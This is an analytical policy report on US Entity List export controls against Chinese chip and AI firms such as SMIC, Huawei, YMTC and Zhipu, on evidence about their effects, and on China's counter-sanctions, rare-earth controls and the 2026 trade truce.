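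Slow production is a weakness of Huawei's Ascend processors. JP Morgan estimates that one takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three months on comparable TSMC processes, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*.

Lithography is the harder limit. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, but only by using the fourfold method on more layers. They expect the step to N+4 to be more difficult than the step to N+3.

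*SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's revenue passed $3 billion for the first time in the second quarter of 2026 and that its factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity. Third-quarter revenue was $3.19 billion, not far below its revenue for all of 2020, the year BIS listed it. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) quotes the company's co-chief executive, who named power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers as the AI-related products that had beaten expectations. These are mostly ordinary chips that sit around an AI processor, so the record revenue is weak evidence about N+3.

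SMIC is no longer the only firm with its N+2 and N+3 process technology. Ahmad and Wagner report that it is licensing both processes to Hua Hong because the government instructed it to. An Entity List entry for SMIC does not cover the knowledge Hua Hong's engineers have already gained.

### How many Ascend chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from 200,000 to 800,000 AI chips. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* collects the lower estimates, including one the Commerce Department gave in June 2025. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported Huawei's plans, citing people familiar with them who gave the figures in dies.

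| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 200,000 chips | None | Official statement |
| SemiAnalysis, a research firm | 200,000 to 300,000 chips | None | Memory supply |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000 to 400,000 chips | None | Company plans |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 chips | 1 million chips | Top of the public range, with growth |
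| McGuire, high case | 800,000 chips | 2 million chips | Median case doubled |
| Gulf News | Up to 1 million dies | 1.6 million dies | Company plans |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips | Analysts' figures for 2025; memory supply for 2026 |

Part of the disagreement may be about what to count. The older Ascend 910B has one die and the 910C has two. Gulf News reported that Huawei was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs in 2025, which would use 400,000 dies. If Huawei put the remaining 600,000 of its million dies into 910Bs, it made 800,000 chips in total, which is Epoch AI's figure. An analyst who counted only 910Cs would get 200,000. Huawei also reserved about 100,000 units for itself and possibly some state projects, so the real split was probably somewhat different.

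None of these numbers comes from a factory count. The Huawei entries in Epoch AI's database of chip sales combine other analysts' estimates. Its 2026 figure is more independent because it adds up the memory available from each source, but half of that figure is a reported Huawei plan to ship 750,000 units of one model. *The Wall Street Journal* also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. The agreement is reassuring, but it is not a separate check if both numbers came from Huawei.

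A fair range for Huawei's 2026 supply is about 800,000 to 2 million chips. The low end assumes 1.6 million dies, with two per chip. Whatever the true figure, demand is higher. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, noted the company's "candid admission that supply cannot keep up" at its September conference.

### Ascend against Nvidia

The more powerful version of the Ascend 950, the 950DT, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly half as many as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. The comparison with Nvidia's current chips depends on the measure. Epoch AI's figures, in which the Huawei price is an assumption, are:

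| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 2,000 trillion | 13,500 trillion | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth per second | 4 terabytes | 8 terabytes | 2 times |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 | |
| Operations per dollar | 0.10 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 3.4 times |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 gigabytes | 0.2 gigabytes | None |

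The last row matters for running a finished model, because a chip generating long answers spends much of its time fetching the model from memory. On paper, a buyer might get similar value from either chip for that work, but in practice Nvidia's better software uses more of its chips' capacity. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C, which has higher rated performance than the 950, performed about 60 percent as well as an H100.

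Huawei makes up some of the difference by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. This helps a customer who can get 384 chips, but it doesn't increase the number Huawei can make.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will have the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia's 5.9 million will have that of 23 million. On those estimates, Huawei's total is about 3.8 percent of Nvidia's. McGuire, writing in December 2025 with different assumptions, put it at under 3 percent in his median case and about 4 percent in his high one. Doubling Huawei's volume would raise Epoch's figure only to about 8 percent, so the conclusion that Huawei is far behind Nvidia is much safer than any estimate of how many chips it makes.

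Both analysts expect the best Nvidia chip to be about 17 times as powerful as the best Huawei chip during 2027. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that Huawei has since brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters and should have it ready in the first quarter of 2027. If it doubles the 950's performance as planned, it will roughly match Nvidia's H200, announced in 2023. That would narrow the gap for a while, though Nvidia will also be selling newer chips by then.

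### High-bandwidth memory

Epoch AI's calculation for 2026 shows where Huawei's memory comes from.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory, from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

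About a third of the chips still depend on foreign memory, and only 16 percent use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Huawei has designed its chips around the shortage. The 950PR handles the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory bandwidth. Huawei keeps the scarce memory for the 950DT, which it intends for work that needs the bandwidth.

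Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its foreign stock this year. It estimates that Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it relies only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Supplies already show signs of strain. *HBM smuggling* (Stan 2026) cites a report in *The Information* that Huawei has told some customers to find their own memory. It also describes a smuggling trade that runs through Hong Kong and hides the memory on decoy processors.

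Chinese producers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are improving. In December 2024, according to Rhodium Group, none of them could make HBM2E, the generation Huawei was then using. CXMT announced in September 2026 that it had begun mass production on its fifth-generation memory platform, though the products it showed were for phones and similar devices. Huawei plans to present its own HBM design, with twice the density of data connections found in current Samsung and SK Hynix products, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), but having a design is still far from making millions of working stacks.

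Even the ordinary memory in Huawei's phones is not all made in China. Ahmad and Wagner found current Samsung chips in the Mate 80 Pro and both Samsung and CXMT chips in the Pro Max. Samsung would normally need a US licence to sell Huawei these chips, so either it had one or Huawei bought them through somebody else.

CXMT, the leading candidate to supply China with domestic high-bandwidth memory, is still not on the Entity List, and its trouble getting equipment comes mostly from export controls that apply to China as a whole. The shortage of this memory, the most serious bottleneck in Huawei's AI business, is therefore weak evidence of the effect of listings.

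### YMTC

YMTC makes flash memory, which keeps data in phones and computers when the power is off. BIS put it on the Entity List in December 2022, citing a risk that it would pass goods to Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision, which were both on the list. The country-wide equipment controls of October 2022 already applied to YMTC's advanced production.

In May 2021 *Nikkei Asia* reported that more than 800 YMTC employees had been working full time for two years to remove American products from the company's supply chain. The campaign must therefore have begun around 2019, the year BIS listed Huawei and more than three years before it listed YMTC. CSIS adds that YMTC formed partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. YMTC also studied which foreign firms supplied parts to its American equipment makers, then tried to buy from those firms directly.

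The controls still hurt YMTC. It shelved its 232-layer memory chip and, in early 2023, reportedly cut about a tenth of its staff. China's main state semiconductor investment fund, known as the Big Fund, then put about 12.9 billion yuan ($1.9 billion) into the company within months of the US listing.

The retreat was temporary. Engineers who took apart a Chinese consumer drive in late 2023 found a 232-layer YMTC chip, and in early 2025 they found one with about 270 layers, which put YMTC close to its foreign competitors in layer count.

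YMTC does not publish regular production figures. Industry estimates put its capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, with a target of 150,000 for 2025, and its share of world flash shipments at around a tenth or slightly more in 2025. It was reportedly aiming for a 15 percent share by the end of 2026. It also planned to try out a production line built entirely from Chinese tools. The company appeared to be growing as of 2025, though some of these figures are targets.

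Flash memory was well suited to this because its makers add capacity mainly by stacking more layers. Stacking depends on deposition and etching machines, where Chinese suppliers such as Naura and AMEC have made the most progress. SMIC needs ever finer lithography, for which it has no comparable domestic supplier. YMTC's recovery is therefore a poor guide to how fast SMIC can end its dependence on foreign machines. YMTC is more likely to be limited by how many good Chinese tools it can get and how long its foreign ones keep running.

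### Zhipu

BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. The company said the listing would not substantially affect its business.

Zhipu did not slow its releases in 2025. In July it published GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters, and in February 2026 it followed with GLM-5, which has 744 billion. Curbs on rented computing may now delay their successor, GLM-5.5.

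Zhipu has been most open about its chips when the details reflect well on Chinese suppliers. In January 2026 it said it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Huawei Ascend processors. This is evidence that a listed developer can train a model without Nvidia, though an image generator is much smaller than a leading language model. When Zhipu released GLM-5, it emphasised that the model could run on chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese firms, but running a model is much easier than training one. Zhipu has disclosed less about the hardware it used to train its largest models.

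The company spent about 1.6 billion yuan ($220 million) on research in the first half of 2025, more than eight times its revenue, according to its prospectus. Roughly 70 percent of the research spending paid for computing services.

Zhipu's revenue was 312 million yuan (about $43 million) in 2024. In the first half of 2025, just after the listing, it was 191 million yuan, more than four times as much as in the same period a year earlier. Losses also grew, to 2.4 billion yuan in the half-year. The firm had lost heavily before it was listed too, so the losses were largely due to the cost of competing in AI.

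Zhipu, which was on the Entity List, raised about HK$4.3 billion ($558 million) by selling shares in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026. Its rival MiniMax, which was not on the list, raised about $620 million there a day later. MiniMax's shares doubled on their first day, while Zhipu's rose by about 13 percent. Zhipu's place on the Entity List might explain some of the difference. But investors might also have valued Zhipu less because it sold mainly to Chinese businesses and government bodies, while MiniMax earned much of its revenue from consumers abroad. Zhipu's shares rose steeply in the following weeks.

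The listing took away Zhipu's chance of buying H200s under the relaxed policy of January 2026, along with easy access to ordinary American hardware and software. Zhipu kept its rented computing, bank accounts, customers and investors. It also kept access to publicly available research and open-source code, which generally fall outside the EAR.

Zhipu's loss of direct chip purchases will matter more if the November 2026 rule also blocks it from renting chips. The company would then have to rely more on domestic chips and on foreign chips already in China.

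### The cost to American suppliers

It is impossible to tell from a single firm's results what would have happened without a listing, so economists try to estimate this by comparing affected firms with similar unaffected ones. The best-known study, *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines American suppliers. It covers 732 Chinese companies and institutions from three BIS lists, about three-fifths from the Entity List and the rest from the Military End-User and Unverified lists. It uses a commercial database of business relationships to identify the American firms that sold to them.

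To measure the immediate damage, they studied how share prices responded to 250 announcements affecting 156 American suppliers between 2010 and 2022. They compared each share's movement with what they would have expected given the market as a whole. Over the 20 days after an announcement, the suppliers' shares did 2.5 percent worse than expected. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, which multiplied by 156 gives about $130 billion.

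The figure is a one-time fall in the companies' market value, not a loss of sales. It is also a rough estimate. For a slightly different period, ending two days after the announcement, the estimated loss was 2.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 3.8 percent, or about $80 billion to $200 billion for the same companies.

To measure longer-term effects, the study compared suppliers with firms of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but had no listed customers. It followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after. Relative to the comparison firms, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level.

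The main comparison may exaggerate these results because it leaves out 17 cases in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. Dropping the mildest cases tends to make the average effect look larger. Crosignani and colleagues report that including the 17 cases gives similar but noisier results.

The suppliers did not find new customers at home or in allied countries within three years. They also became more cautious about China, ending 50 to 75 percent more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers and forming 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones.

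Critics of export controls fear a spiral in which lost Chinese sales lead to less investment, weaker products and further lost sales. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* notes that the study offers little support for this so far, because the affected firms kept their capital spending steady and cut jobs instead. The sample ends before the boom in AI spending, which has since given Nvidia and the equipment makers more orders than they can easily fill, so losing a Chinese customer may hurt them less today.

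### What the listed Chinese firms did

Crosignani and colleagues also found that listed Chinese firms ended more relationships with American suppliers than comparable firms did, and began more with Chinese ones. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Revenue rose at foreign companies outside the United States that already sold to the listed firms, especially those based in countries allied with Washington.

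A count of suppliers does not measure the quality of their goods. If a factory replaces an American inspection machine with a Chinese one that misses half the defects, the count stays the same. The result therefore shows that listed firms found other sellers quickly, but not that they got goods of the same quality.

Evidence on research and patents suggests that Chinese firms have put more effort into innovation in response to American controls. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes a study finding that controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. Crosignani and colleagues cite work by Han, Jiang and Mei that also links American controls to more Chinese innovation.

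A 2007 rule required licences for certain goods that might serve the Chinese military. By one estimate, affected Chinese firms' total imports of those goods from all countries fell by about 55 percent, so other foreign sellers did not make up the difference. The same firms increased their research spending by about half. Because officials chose goods rather than firms, this evidence avoids some of the bias in studies of listed companies. But the goods did not include cutting-edge lithography machines, and higher research spending does not show that the firms developed working substitutes.

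The evidence on revenue is mostly from individual cases, which conflict. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, while SMIC's has multiplied since its listing. Neither figure by itself measures the effect of being listed.

### Why listed firms are hard to compare

BIS tends to list firms because they are large, technically promising or close to the state, and such firms would probably have grown faster than others even without being listed.

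Suppose a chip firm spends 100 million yuan a year on research when BIS lists it, and 160 million three years later. Over the same period, spending at similar unlisted firms rises from 100 million to 130 million. The usual method would count the extra 30 million as the effect of the listing. But perhaps Beijing had already chosen the firm as a national champion and would have brought its spending to 150 million regardless, in which case the listing added only 10 million.

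Researchers check for this by comparing the two groups' trends before the listing. Those trends were parallel in the New York Fed study. But the check can't detect plans that had not yet taken effect, such as a new factory due to open the following year, even if those plans were why BIS listed the firm.

Subsidies make the effects of listings even harder to measure. The Big Fund invested in YMTC soon after the company was listed, and YMTC's growth since then reflects both events. The investment counts as part of the listing's effect only if Beijing made it because of the listing. Company accounts can show how large a subsidy was, but not why the government granted it.

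Listings also affect the unlisted firms used for comparison. The New York Fed study found that American suppliers dropped unlisted Chinese customers too, and YMTC began replacing American products after it saw what happened to others. If listing one firm changes the behaviour of its unlisted competitors, a comparison between them will miss the part of the effect that they share. That could understate a listing's effect, whether that effect is harm or a push towards self-reliance.

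Since October 2022, country-wide controls on chips and equipment have made the effects of listings even harder to measure. These controls affect listed and unlisted firms at the same time, and they have the greatest effect on advanced factories, which are often listed.

### Do listings speed up self-sufficiency?

Rhodium Group wrote in 2024 that American controls had accelerated China's campaign to make its own chips, which it called an "uncomfortable truth". There is good evidence that the controls increased China's effort. According to CSIS, the ZTE and Huawei cases in 2018 and 2019 turned self-sufficiency from an industrial policy goal into a national security priority. The Chinese government has committed more than $100 billion to it. Wilbur Ross, then US commerce secretary, complained in May 2020 that Huawei had stepped up its attempts to replace American technology since its listing.

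Listings also gave Chinese suppliers customers they had struggled to win. Factory managers have little reason to risk a Chinese machine when they can buy a proven American one. If the American machine may become unavailable or impossible to repair, they are more willing to try Chinese equipment, which gives its makers the experience they need to improve. Sales at China's five largest publicly traded makers of chip-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of at least 30 percent in each of the nine quarters before Rhodium's report. Ahmad and Wagner describe how Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities also built their own design software after Huawei lost access to American tools.

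A counterargument is that China would have replaced foreign chip technology anyway. It set up the Big Fund in 2014 and announced Made in China 2025, a plan to replace foreign technology in major industries, in 2015, before the United States listed ZTE, Huawei and SMIC. Toolmakers also benefited from extensive factory building, much of it for older chips that the United States did not restrict. In November, industry observers told the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, that substitution would continue whether Washington tightened or relaxed its controls. If they are right, further listings would do little to increase it.

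Greater effort has not produced enough advanced chips either. In 2023 industry experts told CSIS that China's toolmakers together could supply less than 10 percent of the types of advanced equipment that a 7-nanometre factory needs. That figure is probably out of date, but SMIC still relies on foreign lithography, and Huawei's total AI output is still a few percent of Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect a near-complete takeover by Chinese firms. Market share can mislead, because these firms could supply 90 percent of a market that is much smaller than it would be if buyers could get all the chips they wanted.

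Critics and supporters of listings are partly talking about different things, because a listing can speed up a firm's progress and still leave it worse off for years. Suppose a chipmaker produces 100 units a year with foreign help and grows by 10 percent annually. A listing cuts its output to 40 units, but growth rises to 30 percent because the firm works harder on domestic tools and gets more state money. It takes about five and a half years to reach the output it would have had without the listing. Critics can correctly say that the listing tripled the firm's growth rate, and supporters that it held the firm back throughout that time.

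Which view is right depends on how much the firm loses at first and how much faster it then grows. Listings have probably led Chinese firms to replace foreign ordinary parts, design software and several kinds of equipment sooner than they otherwise would have. The case is much weaker for advanced AI chips, because the missing pieces are lithography and high-bandwidth memory, which would have been hard to replace however strong the incentive.

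### Evidence that could settle it

A firm's use of Chinese equipment should rise faster after it is listed than at similar unlisted firms if listings speed up substitution, but at about the same rate if Beijing's programme is the cause.

YMTC and CXMT come close to a matched pair for measuring the effect of a listing. Both make memory chips with heavy state support, but only YMTC has been on the Entity List since 2022. Annual figures for the share of Chinese tools in each company's equipment purchases would be more informative than any count of patents or suppliers. The comparison would have to account for the different machines the two kinds of memory need, and for CXMT's expectation since 2024 that it would be listed too.

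The more than 100 firms whose approved listings Washington is holding back offer a larger sample. The delay is due to relations with China, not to the firms themselves. If Commerce eventually publishes only some of the names, for reasons unrelated to the firms' performance, economists could compare the two groups without most of the usual selection problem. The comparison would work best for firms that don't know their listings have been approved, but DeepSeek and CXMT already know about theirs.

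Measures of output would also have to improve. A Chinese-made tool in a factory may be idle or doing undemanding work. A better measure is how many good chips a line with no foreign machines produces, and at what cost. YMTC's trial line could provide the first serious evidence for flash memory if the company ever publishes its yields.

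## Chinese countermeasures and US restraint

Washington is holding back the approved listings because it fears how Beijing would respond. Since 2020 China has built legal tools that partly copy the American ones, but most have done little harm to American companies. China's control over rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, is a far more serious threat.

### What each tool does to a company

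Two law firms' guides, Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) and WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire*, describe the main tools:

| Tool | Date | Effect on a company |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable entity list | September 2020 | A listed foreign company can lose the right to trade with China, invest there or send staff |
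| Blocking rules | January 2021 | Companies in China may not comply with a foreign measure that the commerce ministry names in a prohibition order |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | June 2021 | China can freeze a foreign company's assets there and ban dealings with it; Chinese companies can sue those who carry out foreign sanctions against them |
| Export control list | Law of December 2020, detailed rules of December 2024 | Exporters may not supply a listed company with Chinese dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses |
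| Supply-chain regulation (Order 834) | April 2026 | China can punish a company for unlawful inquiries into Chinese supply chains, and impose special levies or trade bans |
| Regulation on foreign jurisdiction (Order 835) | April 2026 | China can forbid cooperation with a foreign investigation or rule, raid offices, and put those who promote such rules on a "malicious entity" list |

WilmerHale compares China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law to OFAC's SDN List, and China's export control list to BIS's Entity List. The legal effects are similar, but a Chinese asset freeze hurts only companies with assets in China, while US sanctions can hurt nearly every large company because it needs dollars.

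China has used its sanctions and unreliable entity lists mostly against American arms makers, few of which sell anything there. Palmer Luckey, who founded the arms maker Anduril, called his listing a "Christmas gift". The number of parties added under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law fell from 113 in 2024 to 39 in 2025, while additions to the unreliable entity list rose from three to 76.

When Beijing needs a company's civilian products, it usually lists a defence subsidiary and leaves out the parent. In December 2025 it went a little further and listed "Boeing in St. Louis", where Boeing builds military aircraft. In October 2025 it put TechInsights, the Canadian firm that found a TSMC chip inside Huawei's AI processor, on the unreliable entity list and barred Chinese organisations from giving the firm information.

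The supply-chain regulation could also weaken American export controls by discouraging suppliers from checking on Chinese customers. BIS expects suppliers to investigate who owns a Chinese customer and where goods will end up. Chinese authorities can now punish a supplier whose investigators break Chinese law while collecting that information in China. The regulation does not ban all such inquiries, but China's laws on data and state secrets are broad, so a cautious supplier may ask fewer questions.

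### The prohibition order of May 2, 2026

The commerce ministry had not used the 2021 blocking rules for more than five years when it issued its first prohibition order, eight days after OFAC put Hengli's refinery on the SDN List. The order covers US sanctions on Hengli and four smaller refineries, all accused of buying Iranian oil. According to the Chinese law firm Fangda, the order states that the asset freezes and transaction bans on the five "shall not be recognized, enforced, or complied with".

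The order binds Chinese people and companies, foreigners in China, and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies (Debevoise, *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations*, 2026). A company that breaks it can receive a warning, a correction order or a fine. The blocking rules do not specify the size of the fine.

Fangda stresses that the order is narrow. The order does not reject American sanctions on Iran in general or force anyone to do business with the five refineries. A company can still turn down a refinery for commercial reasons, such as cost or lack of insurance, but not because of its SDN listing.

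### A foreign bank with a branch in Shanghai

Suppose a German bank has a branch in Shanghai and a correspondent account in New York. A Chinese plastics maker asks the branch to pay Hengli's refinery 70 million yuan (about $10 million) for raw materials. The branch has four main choices:

| What the branch does | Risk from Washington | Risk from Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the payment | Secondary sanctions for a significant transaction | None |
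| Refuses and cites the SDN List | None | Penalty from the ministry, and a lawsuit |
| Refuses for a commercial reason | None | Lower, if the reason is convincing |
| Gets an exemption from the commerce ministry, then refuses | None | None under the order |

In theory, the exemption is the safest choice. The bank must explain to the ministry why it needs one and how much it should cover, and the ministry normally has 30 days to decide. But applying also shows the Chinese government that the bank wants to obey OFAC, and the ministry can refuse.

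An American bank has less freedom because its Shanghai branch is part of a US company. Making the payment would directly violate US law unless OFAC licensed it.

The order changes the calculation for banks facing secondary sanctions. Before it, a bank had only to compare p × L, its expected loss from a US sanction, with π, its profit from the customer. With the order in force, the bank should drop the customer only when

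p × L > π + q × M

Here q is the probability that Beijing punishes the bank for dropping the customer, and M is the profit it would lose in China.

Suppose the German bank earns $5 billion a year from its dollar business, $300 million in China and $5 million from Hengli-related payments. It thinks keeping those payments carries a 1 percent risk of losing its dollar business, an expected loss of $50 million. Subtracting the $5 million the payments earn leaves an expected net loss of $45 million, so the bank should drop them if q is below 15 percent ($45 million ÷ $300 million).

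A large Chinese bank might have the same dollar business but earn $40 billion at home. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.11 percent, or one chance in 900. Beijing is very unlikely to close one of its own biggest banks, so M is too high in this example. But the government appoints the heads of the large state banks, which gives it less drastic ways to make them comply.

### Lawsuits against companies that obey

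Chinese companies had begun suing over compliance with American sanctions before the order. Morrison Foerster describes the case of Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company. In July 2023 Haiyue sent about $40 million to a Hong Kong oil trader through two American correspondent banks, which never completed the transfers. OFAC put the trader on the SDN List seven months later, alleging it was a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The banks then told Haiyue that the money was frozen or had been "released to OFAC".

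In February and March 2026 Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai for the $40 million plus interest. Both courts accepted the cases, which were still pending in July. OFAC had never sanctioned Haiyue itself. If Haiyue wins, an American bank could have to pay the same transfer twice, once into a blocked account in the United States and again from its Chinese subsidiary's money.

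Wingtech's claim for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) over Nexperia also relies on the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, though the measures in dispute are Dutch.

The May order gives future plaintiffs a stronger argument. Haiyue has to persuade a court that freezing its money was a "discriminatory" measure against a Chinese company, whereas one of the five refineries could cite the order.

### How companies have responded

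There is little public evidence that the order has changed how companies behave. Morrison Foerster's July survey of enforcement mentioned no penalties for breaking the order. Fangda expected many multinationals to continue weighing the risks case by case.

Companies have good reason not to disclose whether they comply with US sanctions. A bank would risk a lawsuit in China by announcing that it had dropped Hengli because of OFAC, and US sanctions by announcing that it had kept Hengli. The commercial exception also makes compliance hard to detect, since a bank can close an account without mentioning sanctions.

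The order has probably mattered most to Chinese banks, which now have a legal reason to refuse when the Treasury asks them to drop a refinery as a client. Washington has not sanctioned a large Chinese bank since the order, though it may have held back mainly to protect the trade truce.

### No known order covers chip controls

By July 2026 China had twice used its powers to forbid compliance with foreign measures, and neither case involved chips. In the second case, on May 15, the justice ministry barred everyone from helping with a European Union subsidy investigation of Nuctech, which makes security scanners. The ministry acted under Order 835, a regulation the government had issued only a month earlier. No known order since the Nuctech case forbids compliance with American export controls on chips.

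Fangda explains that the 2021 rules mainly target foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from dealing with third countries. That description fits the rule that stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei much better than it fits a US ban on Nvidia's exports from America to China. Order 835 is broad enough to cover both.

The more serious obstacle is practical, because China cannot compel companies abroad to supply its firms. It can order Hengli's bank in Shanghai to keep an account open, but not a factory in Taiwan to make Huawei's processors. It has more power over the Chinese subsidiary of a toolmaker such as Tokyo Electron, whose engineers service machines for Chinese foundries. But if it ordered the subsidiary to ignore American rules, the parent might stop sending spare parts or close the subsidiary, and the foundries would lose the service Beijing was trying to protect.

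### Rare earths

China can use rare earths to hurt American companies without controlling anyone's subsidiary. It refines roughly 90 percent of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets. Carmakers, weapons makers and builders of chipmaking machines use them.

China imposed export controls on several rare earths in April 2025, during a tariff fight with the United States. Exporters had to wait for licences, and in May Ford shut a plant in Chicago for about a week because it was short of magnets.

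On October 9, ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, China announced a much broader set of controls. They also covered certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Beijing borrowed several American methods:

- **Foreign-made goods:** Some products made abroad, such as magnets, would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up just 0.1 percent of their value.
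- **Ownership:** The restrictions on listed foreign companies would extend to subsidiaries in which they held at least 50 percent.
- **Advanced chips:** The ministry would review exports case by case if the materials were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below.

Under the first of these, a Japanese magnet that sold for $100 could need a Chinese licence if it contained 10 cents' worth of Chinese rare earths. Under the usual American threshold, the figure would be $25.

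President Trump threatened to impose an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. He and Xi Jinping settled the dispute at a meeting in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls for the same period. The April controls stayed in place, though China promised to make licences easier to get.

### The truce until January 2027

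Both governments have since extended these suspensions by two months. Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the extension on September 23, 2026, as Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) quotes him as wanting "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". He said China was buying the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised but was falling short on other farm products.

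The main suspensions related to technology do not all end on the same day:

| Suspended measure | Government | End of suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | United States | January 10, 2027 |
| Rare-earth and related controls of October 2025 | China | January 10, 2027 |
| Trade and investment bans on 11 American companies on the unreliable entity list | China | Two months from November 10, 2026 |
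| Ban on dual-use exports to 16 American companies | China | Two months from November 10, 2026 |
| Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | China | January 27, 2027 |

China announced the ban in the last row in December 2024, one day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and added many Chinese chip firms to the Entity List. People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) notes that the suspended clause also requires stricter checks on graphite exports.

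While the measures are suspended, Chinese companies must still apply before dealing with any of the 11 listed firms (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms*, 2026), and exporters need licences to supply the 16 (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). Beijing has in effect replaced two bans with licensing, so it can still slow deliveries to a particular company during the truce.

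The September talks also produced an agreement to cut tariffs on about $30 billion worth of goods from each country. Xinhua's *Eighth round of China-U.S. economic and trade consultations yields positive consensus* (2026) lists toys and home appliances on the American side and farm products, medical devices and coal on the Chinese side, but does not mention chips. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

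### Ten American companies in June 2026

Both governments kept listing companies during the truce. On June 22, 2026, about two weeks after the Pentagon updated its list of Chinese military companies, China added ten American companies to its export control list. Its commerce ministry cited the Pentagon's update as the reason, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). The listing immediately barred anyone in any country from transferring Chinese dual-use goods to the ten companies.

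On the same day, China's finance ministry barred 46 American companies from government procurement (Tao and Qi, 2026, *China adds 10 US firms to export control list*). The measure closely matched the Pentagon's ban on buying from listed Chinese companies.

Eight of the ten make drones, military vehicles or other defence equipment. The other two, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are trying to build a rare-earth supply chain outside China, and the Pentagon agreed in 2025 to become MP Materials' largest shareholder. If these two companies need Chinese equipment or materials, the ban could delay the projects that would weaken China's threat. The damage depends on how much they still buy from China and whether other countries can supply it.

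### The unpublished listings

Reuters reported on June 16, 2026 (*US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, Miami Herald) that the interagency committee had approved listing DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but Commerce did not publish the entries. One source said at least 75 Chinese companies in advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and AI models had gone through the committee.

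The other candidates were less well known. Several had supplied parts for Russian drones recovered in Poland in September 2025. A third source told Reuters that officials had identified dozens of companies as security risks for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. Officials also considered makers of drones and robot dogs for China's military.

People familiar with the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese parties for fear of raising tensions. BIS did not directly explain the gap in listings, but told Reuters that it used many enforcement tools, including the Entity List, "on a daily basis".

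China's foreign ministry responded by repeating its opposition to the Entity List. Experts quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the reported delay "a positive signal".

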